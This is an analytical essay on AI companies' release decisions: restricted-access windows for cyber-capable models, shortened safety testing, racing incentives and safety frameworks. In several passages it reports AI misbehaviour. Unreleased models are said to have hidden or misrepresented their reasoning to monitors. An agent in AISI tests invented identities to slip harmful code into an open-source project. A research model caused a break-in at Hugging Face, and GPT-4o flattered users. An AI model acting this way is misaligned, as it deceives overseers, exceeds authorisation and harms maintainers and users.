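The first part, 4/4.95 or 81%, is the chance that the defender finishes before attackers find a substitute if the window never closes. The second part, 1 − e^(−4.95 × 0.25) or 71%, is the chance that at least one of them succeeds within three months. Multiplying the two gives a 57% chance that the defender finishes first within the window. Attackers come first in 14% of cases, and in the other 29% neither has succeeded when the window closes.

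| Change to the example | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Defenders need one month on average | 89% |
| Defenders need 4.8 months on average | 42% |
| Attackers need 5.5 months on average | 51% |
| Attackers never find a substitute | 63% |
| The window lasts 13 days, like Carbon's | 13% |
| The window lasts six months | 74% |
| The window never closes | 81% |

The defenders' speed matters much more here than the attackers'. Tripling the defenders' speed raises the chance by 32 points, while removing the attackers altogether raises it by only 6. Anthropic's partners were already short of people to check and fix flaws in June, so more help with repairs would probably have protected more systems than a few extra weeks of secrecy.

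Even a long window can achieve little. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Commey therefore recommends tying public release to results, such as tested patches, rather than to a date.

The 57% depends on several assumptions, including a constant rate, which allows a few defenders to finish on the first day and others to take a year. If every defender instead took just under three months, the chance would be 79%, and if they all took just over three months, it would be zero.

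Attackers may not find substitutes at a constant rate either. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The midpoint, 5.5 months, gives the 51% in the table. But if attackers must wait at least four months for such a model, they can't get one within a three-month window, and the chance returns to 63%. The lag between releases is only a rough guide to when attackers get a substitute, since a thief may get a model sooner and a group without enough chips may never manage to run it.

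The formula also assumes that defenders and attackers progress independently, but a leak from a selected defender or a published report of a flaw could help both. The 57% figure describes one typical deployment, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the world's software is safe. If the selected defenders look after half of the exposed systems, only about 29% of all exposed systems are protected in time.

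Finally, the calculation assumes that the company keeps to its date and that everyone gets the full model when the window closes. But a company may release early if a rival launches. Anthropic released Fable to the public with its cyber abilities blocked, while its partners kept access to them. As long as the safeguards hold, the window for defenders never closes, which is the 81% case. Google also kept guardrails on the public version, so Carbon's 13% is too low.

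Commey also compared which policy would be best for society: permanent control of access, a window in which defenders get access first, or immediate publication of the weights with or without safeguards. At the basic settings, a 1.72-year window did slightly better than publishing with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of settings, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, the window in 31% and permanent control in 18%. These shares aren't probabilities, because the settings are illustrative and not measured. When Commey widened the ranges of the settings, permanent control was best in 32% of combinations.

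### Protection or advertising

Anthropic and Google describe their restrictions as protection. The programmer Simon Willison, who works for neither, agreed in Anthropic's case (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The companies' best evidence is the flaws the models found. Developers confirmed and fixed one in OpenBSD that had survived 27 years of human review, and the same model could have found it for a criminal. The head start was meant to let partners fix flaws before comparable models became available, but the evidence is missing a count of how many they fixed in that time.

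A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google*, called some of OpenAI's caution over Astra a "safety pose" for regulators and business customers, though he also said the model had crossed a real threshold of ability.

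Advertising doesn't fully explain what Anthropic did. The company promised partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and kept a finished model off the public market for nine weeks. The publicity may have been worth that much, but an announcement alone would have been far cheaper. As Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic began selling a public version less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The quick change could mean that the danger was exaggerated, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's account that it spent those months building safeguards.

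### An advantage for the chosen partners

Restricting access to a model also gives the selected companies a tool their competitors lack. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could improve them with a model that smaller security firms couldn't use. Google and Microsoft, which build models that compete with Claude, were also partners, so the restriction did not keep Mythos Preview from some of the rivals best able to learn from it.

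Anthropic chose companies whose software many people depend on. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Fixing this software protects far more people than working with randomly chosen partners would have, including people who have never heard of Anthropic.

This defence is stronger when outsiders can see how a company chooses who gets access. In July Google limited an earlier security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners without publishing selection criteria or a date for general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Anthropic's application process, which began in October, is fairer because firms can ask for access without waiting to be invited.

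Commey explains why even a well-intentioned developer might restrict a model for too long. Controlled access protects its subscription income and gives it data about how people use the model, while the defenders it shuts out bear the harm. A company can also release a model too freely, publishing the weights to undercut a competitor's product, because it doesn't bear the harm from the misuse that follows.

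### Keeping the best model inside the company

A company can also use a model itself and never sell it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used both models "heavily" for coding, generating data and tasks the models carry out on their own. Model 2 was a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

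Its explanation is plausible, since a modest improvement may not justify the cost of testing and launching another product. But a company that uses a stronger model for its own research benefits without selling it. Holding back a model therefore doesn't slow the race if the company uses it to build the next one. An analyst similarly told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it carried on internally while others slowed down.

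By November the question had become whether the strongest models could be released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought future models should stay inside the companies, with the public getting only products built on them. Others wanted to stop training new models.

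An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But neither company's reply contradicts their account, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's warning about internal models. OpenAI's investigation found that one of its own unreleased research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the model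 can still do harm while the company tests or uses it.

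## Protecting the time for testing

Testing is the main way a company learns what a model might do to its customers or inside its own systems. Much of that testing happens between the end of training and the launch, when the model earns nothing and competitors are selling theirs. A company that cuts a week of testing can start selling a week earlier, and outsiders can rarely tell that the tests were shortened.

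### From a finished model to a launch

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers most of the work that precedes a launch. The table lists that work in a typical order, though companies run several steps at once.

| Step | What happens | How a deadline can shorten it |
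|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Staff and experts measure whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Automatic tests still run, but experts get fewer sessions |
| Attempts to provoke misuse | Testers called red teamers try to get harmful answers and to defeat the filters | They try fewer methods |
| Trial use by staff | Employees work with the model while software monitors what it does | Rare misbehaviour has less time to appear |
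| Outside evaluators | Independent groups run their own tests | They get a few days, an early version or no access |
| Fixes | The company retrains the model or adjusts its filters, then repeats the affected tests | The company adds a quick filter and skips the repeats |
| Decision and system card | Advisers and executives weigh the results, and the company publishes them | Advisers read in a hurry, and the card comes out late |

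A deadline hardly affects automatic tests, because a computer can run them overnight. When time is short, developers first cut back the steps that need people and those that can't begin until others end. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked panels of chemistry and biology experts to plan attacks with the model's help and rate how useful it was. It also gave five teams, each with biologists and language-model specialists, 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts then graded the plans.

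Slow steps such as expert review can change the conclusion. On two automatic tests of planning how to obtain a virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. But experts found problems the scores didn't show, such as guessed doses and quantities wrong by a factor of ten. These kinds of weaknesses were a large part of why Anthropic decided that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist.

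### GPT-4o's single week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules on testing for catastrophic risks. In July, The Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that testers had squeezed these evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One source complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

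A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that testing had taken a single week and said this was long enough, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards said, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

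The team had prepared for a short week by holding dry runs and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because nobody would have had to choose between ignoring a bad result and cancelling the event. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises the leaders, could not prepare in the same way, and the team warned the group that it would have little time for analysis.

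The single week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on the model from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch. Part of the work after the launch was on the new voice mode, which customers didn't have yet. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

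Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe followed, so one week of testing may have been enough for this model. That week would be a poor precedent for a model whose results nobody could predict.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025)). Other outlets repeated the story, so their articles are not separate evidence. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

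OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations had become more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Critics also objected that the company ran some tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the released version. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical.

Both replies have some merit. A program can now put thousands of questions to a model in an hour, and six months is a misleading standard because GPT-4 was a much larger step than most later releases. But automated tests catch only the problems their designers thought to look for. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing.

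Testing earlier versions is the better way to meet a deadline, since the company can do the slow tests while training continues. Anthropic describes this practice in its system card for Mythos 5.1. It tested several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and based its judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Most of the expert sessions on biology used an earlier snapshot without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. However, further training can change a model. A company can easily check for this by running the same automatic tests on both versions. If the scores are close, the experts' findings probably still hold. Otherwise, the experts have to test again, which uses up the time saved.

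OpenAI's staff were still asking for more time in December 2025, when some reportedly wanted to postpone GPT-5.2.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish its model card (Google's term for a system card) until 16 April. Before then, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and had already done safety testing and red teaming. Google had also called Bard an "experiment", after a dispute over the chatbot's risk assessment.

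If Google had finished the tests, as Doshi said, writing them up for publication would have taken days and wouldn't have made the model safer. The 22-day gap mattered because outsiders had only Google's word that the tests existed. When the card was published, independent experts complained that it had too little detail for them to judge the tests. Documentation is the easiest step to postpone because it comes last and few customers ask for it. Calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the harm it can do once millions of people can use it.

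### Ten business days for outsiders

By late 2026 Anthropic was publishing, on the day of release, system cards that state how much access outsiders had. The main outside evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests whether models could automate AI research.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Outside access before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | METR ran 38 hard software tasks and one research task |
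| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | METR had 10 business days; AISI had no access |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | METR had 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | METR tested an early snapshot, with findings dated 23 September |

In June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do because the model did too well on the available tasks. METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks, which takes far longer than the ten days it later had with Opus 5.5, when it used five tasks. METR made up for the short access with other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Relying on this evidence leaves METR dependent on the company in a way that a longer test would not, though METR was not paid and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit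 it.

The releases are also so close together that evaluators can hardly finish testing one model before the next comes out. METR published its summary on Opus 5.5 on 22 September and dated its findings on Mythos 5.2 the following day.

Testing early can leave the findings out of date by release, as happened with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared 47 days after METR's findings, so the company had time to act on them. But on 5 November, before the release, METR had published a much larger assessment, based on internal data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts METR's estimate at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR's section of the system card still gave the September findings, though it referred readers to the newer report.

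Britain's AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites people who told the Financial Times that this caused concern in the British government. Anthropic gave no public reason. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source program and invented identities to win a maintainer's approval, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. This response may explain the lack of access better than a deadline does.

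Whatever the reason, AISI missed the period in which Anthropic could change Mythos 5.1's safeguards before launch, as Ticong points out, though it could still test the model later. AISI returned for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz's review of that system card has a section on its tests.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 while it reviewed its safety practices after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it from internal use. A launch date puts no pressure on a test at that stage, though researchers who want a stronger model for their own work may still be impatient. The delay did not slow OpenAI's research much. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns,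 warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

### What racing does to careful work

Nobody has measured whether AI models launched in a hurry have more faults. Companies seldom publish how many days they tested, and there is no agreed way to count faults. Economists have measured how haste affects quality in structural biology, where scientists compete to be first to publish the shapes of proteins.

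Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One score, the resolution, is a physical property of the experiment that scientists can't exaggerate. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts known before work on it began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared the most promising tenth of structures with the least promising tenth.

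The promising structures that other scientists cared about most were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than less promising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein used a comparison group to test whether promising proteins are simply harder to work out. Some federally funded teams have the job of covering as many kinds of protein as possible, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty caused the low quality, these teams should have done just as badly on the promising proteins, but their drop in quality was smaller. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project described as very competitive.

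Later teams repaired most of the damage by redoing the structures, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, and it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

AI companies, like the protein researchers, can't see how far along their rivals are. But improving a protein structure nearly always takes a new experiment, while an AI company can often repair a chatbot in an afternoon. The 0.7 therefore doesn't measure how much worse a rushed chatbot will be, though the survey result that people skip checks under competition doesn't depend on proteins.

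Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, applied the same reasoning to open models on Hugging Face. They took the most downloaded models released in each month of 2024 and traced 66,935 modified versions that others built on them within a year. They used the number of likes from users as a stand-in for quality. Among versions with similar downloads, one released a month later had roughly 3% fewer likes. Versions with twice as many competitors in the same week had 4 or 5% fewer.

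This is evidence that the site rewards speed, which is a reason to rush, but it doesn't show that rushed models are worse. Liu and colleagues caution that likes measure neither technical quality nor safety. They also counted all the likes on a single date in February 2026, when later versions had had less time to collect them, so part of the penalty for lateness may be an artefact.

### Sell first, fix later

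Software companies had a reason to launch early long before chatbots existed. A car maker that discovers a faulty brake after launch must design a fix and then repair every car, but a software company can send its fix to everyone for almost nothing. If the fix takes $200,000 of engineers' time, it costs $20 per customer with 10,000 customers and 2 cents with 10 million. The company therefore gains by launching early, letting customers find the bugs, and fixing them once it has grown.

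*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this. In the model, a company without competitors launches later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because it doesn't count what customers lose by waiting. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers always launches earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company spends more on fixing them. Launching early with bugs can therefore be good for customers as well as for the company.

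Chatbots suit this strategy even better, because the company runs them on its own servers and customers have nothing to install. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found the new version excessively flattering. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the old one. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that the company had no test for flattery and its other test results looked good. Another week of the same tests would probably not have caught the fault.

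However, *Patching the Cloud*, a study of hosted software, points out that a company running its own product bears more of the cost of defects than one that sells copies. This gives the company some reason to be careful, but only about the costs that reach it. A patch also does nothing for people whom a fault has already harmed. OpenAI could easily take down a chatbot that flatters people, but it couldn't recall instructions that someone had already used in a cyberattack.

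### When another week is worth it

A company can compare the revenue it would lose by delaying a release with the expected cost of the faults the delay might prevent. At the rate frontier versions lose share on OpenRouter, a week's delay costs about 6.8% of a version's lifetime revenue. If a week of testing lowers the chance of a serious fault by two percentage points, the delay pays off only when the fault would cost the company more than 3.4 times the version's lifetime revenue (6.8 ÷ 2). For a version that would bring in $2 billion, the week costs $136 million, and the fault would have to cost more than $6.8 billion.

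The threshold falls to between 2 and 2.5 if the market is growing, because the missing week comes when sales are small and so costs 4 or 5%. It falls to about 2 if the company keeps only 60% of its revenue after paying for computing, because the company then loses only the profit on the missing sales.

Each additional week of the same tests is less likely to find a new fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault, and that each week of testing has a 20% chance of finding it if it exists.

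| Week of testing | Lifetime revenue lost | Fall in the chance of a fault (percentage points) | Fault must cost at least (times lifetime revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 2.00 | 3.4 |
| Second | 6.3% | 1.60 | 3.9 |
| Third | 5.9% | 1.28 | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 5.5% | 1.02 | 5.4 |
| Eighth | 4.1% | 0.42 | 9.9 |

A company that expects a fault to cost five times what the version earns should test for three weeks. If it could patch the fault quickly and lose only as much as the version earns, even the first week of testing wouldn't be worthwhile. Patching therefore makes early launches attractive, and a company that cares only about its own income may test briefly without being careless.

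Few faults in a chatbot have cost a company several times the product's revenue. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard's mistake, far more than Bard earned, but share prices can recover. In response to Bing's faults, Microsoft limited its conversations and kept the chatbot running.

The sum leaves out harm to others. Suppose the fault costs the company five times the version's revenue and costs other people the same amount, for example through fraud or an attack on a hospital. The company still stops testing after three weeks, because it doesn't pay for other people's losses. If everyone's losses were counted, the eighth week of testing would also be worthwhile. The true gap could be narrower, because customers lose something while they wait, or wider, because much of the revenue the company gives up goes to a rival and isn't lost to society. No company has published the figures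 needed to work out the gap. The two percentage points are an assumption, and an executive who wants to defend another week of testing has to estimate that number first.

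## Promises, agreements and government rules that make companies wait

A company that tests for another month bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people. It may also fear that its caution will achieve nothing because a less careful competitor will take the lead. Companies have responded by publishing promises, some of which depend on what rivals do, and by asking governments for common rules. In 2026 the US government also began to make some companies wait.

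### Why one company's restraint can hand over the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a very powerful AI in which only the first team to finish matters. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins at 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

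Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution (a safety level of 1), its score is 0.5, and B can win with a safety level just under 0.7. A would then get nothing, so it lowers its safety level to stay ahead. B can keep up by setting its level 0.3 below A's, until A reaches 0.3 and B would have to drop to 0, which makes a disaster certain. A therefore wins at 0.3, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, so closely matched teams take hardly any precautions.

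Full caution would have lost A the race but made the world safer, because B could then have won with a 30% chance of disaster. This assumes that B takes more care when A puts less pressure on it. If B chose a care level of 0.2 whatever A did, a fully careful A would lose to a team with an 80% chance of disaster, when A could have won with a care level just under 0.5. Restraint can therefore help or harm, depending on how the rival responds. Enmity also matters, because at an enmity of 0.2, B would rather let a fully careful A win, which is worth 0.8 to B, than win itself with a care level of 0.7.

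The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, for teams whose capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, a disaster is more likely when more teams compete and less likely when the teams are less hostile to each other. But adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are many of them.

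Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about how they compare with their rivals. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows whether cutting a precaution would change the result, while a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't. AI companies are closer to full knowledge of their rivals' progress than to none, because anyone can test a released model within hours.

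The model assumes a race with a single finish line, so it is more pessimistic than the chatbot business warrants. Chatbot companies overtake one another several times a year, and one that loses a month can recover with its next release. The model fits better if one company's AI could soon speed up that company's research so much that nobody else could catch up.

### How cooperation can hold

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition can push companies to neglect safety, but argue that companies can solve this problem. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They treat it as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperating means keeping to an acceptable standard of safety work, and companies that do so can still compete on everything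 else.

Suppose a company earns these profits:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests fully** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company cuts its tests** | 12 | 4 |

Each company earns more by cutting tests, whatever its rival does, so both cut them and earn 4 instead of the 10 they would earn if both tested fully. If customers or courts punish a company that cuts its tests while its rival doesn't, its earnings might fall from 12 to 8. A company then does better by testing fully if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a company that tests alone also keeps some loyal customers, and earns 3 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third.

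According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if they all cooperate and lose a lot if none do. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. Repeated contests make cooperation more likely too, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

Two industry schemes illustrate why enforcement matters. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. One likely reason is that a government regulator backs the institute and can impose penalties.

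Their advice to be open is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about knowledge because the two concern different facts. Knowing how capable a rival is can frighten a company into hurrying, but knowing how careful the rival is can reassure the company that it won't be cautious alone. AI companies advertise their capabilities far more than their caution.

### What the companies have promised

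A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before use or release. The leading companies all have one, but the frameworks differ in how they treat rivals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

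Under the section headed "Marginal risk", if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortens this to "we may adjust our requirements", the line that critics objected to, according to Fortune (2025).

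Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, though the board can reverse it.

Anthropic's original promise was stricter than its current one. In its first policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to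 following them unilaterally".

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in relation to competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
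| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | None |

The policy doesn't cover the case in the last row, which is the most dangerous one in the race model. In April, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so. The version of 8 July was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans a separate proposal on the speed of research.

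Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it lists no conditions. On 17 April 2026, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels", which it watches for in certain areas. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concluded that the update was an improvement, but that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

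California gives such promises some legal force. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and $1 million is very little to companies of this size. OpenAI has published a separate document on how it meets this law and the EU's rules.

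### For and against clauses that depend on rivals

The best argument for such clauses is that a company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. How little depends on the rival's safeguards. For example, if a rival's filters stop half of the people who try to misuse both models, OpenAI's filters stop 90%, and the two work independently, 55% of those people succeed with at least one model. If OpenAI loosened its filters to stop only 60%, it would still be more protective than its rival, but the share who succeed would rise to 70%. If the rival had no filters, everyone would succeed regardless of OpenAI's filters.

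OpenAI's clause is therefore easy to defend when a rival's model has no safeguards, as can happen when someone removes them from an open-weight model, but much harder to defend when the rival is merely less careful. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should separate the two cases, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful, and does so while losing customers to that rival.

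The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer in the market.

Under Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, a rival's good behaviour obliges Anthropic to do more. Cooperation survives in repeated games through this kind of reciprocity, which reduces what a company can lose by being careful when its rivals are not. A conditional promise may also be more believable than an absolute one that everyone expects the company to break under pressure.

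A conditional promise works only if someone can tell whether the condition holds. Anthropic requires "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful, and admits that it will often lack enough information. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always find reasons to doubt such evidence. Anthropic's argument also assumes that its rivals would keep racing whatever it did. In the race model, restraint is harmful because of this assumption, so the argument fails if rivals would slow down in response.

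Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that companies had spent years resisting laws that would have bound all of them. He said this resistance had created the race they now cite as their reason for loosening their promises.

### Astra in August, and Anthropic's delay in November

OpenAI's promises were tested in August 2026, when it was evaluating its next flagship model, Astra, and could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It slowed the release and paused some of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

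On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip" in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

OpenAI released Astra in September with its cyber abilities restricted. This was less than the halt in development that its framework requires for a Critical model, but the framework doesn't specify what to do when the company merely can't rule out that level, which left OpenAI to interpret the rule. OpenAI said it was also rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical.

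OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the delay. In late October, Astra was within two points of the leading model on one widely used index. This fits the earlier estimate that a company that keeps doing research during a delay loses some sales but little of its technical standing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, so continuing at full speed had a downside for OpenAI too.

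Three months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause on the general release of new advanced models.

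A six-week delay would cost a frontier model about a third of its lifetime revenue in a market of constant size, and perhaps a quarter in a growing one, if it lost share at the rate such models do on OpenRouter. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. Investors may have thought the delay would prevent something worse, or taken it as a sign that the model was very strong. Either way, the jump weakens the claim that no company can afford to wait.

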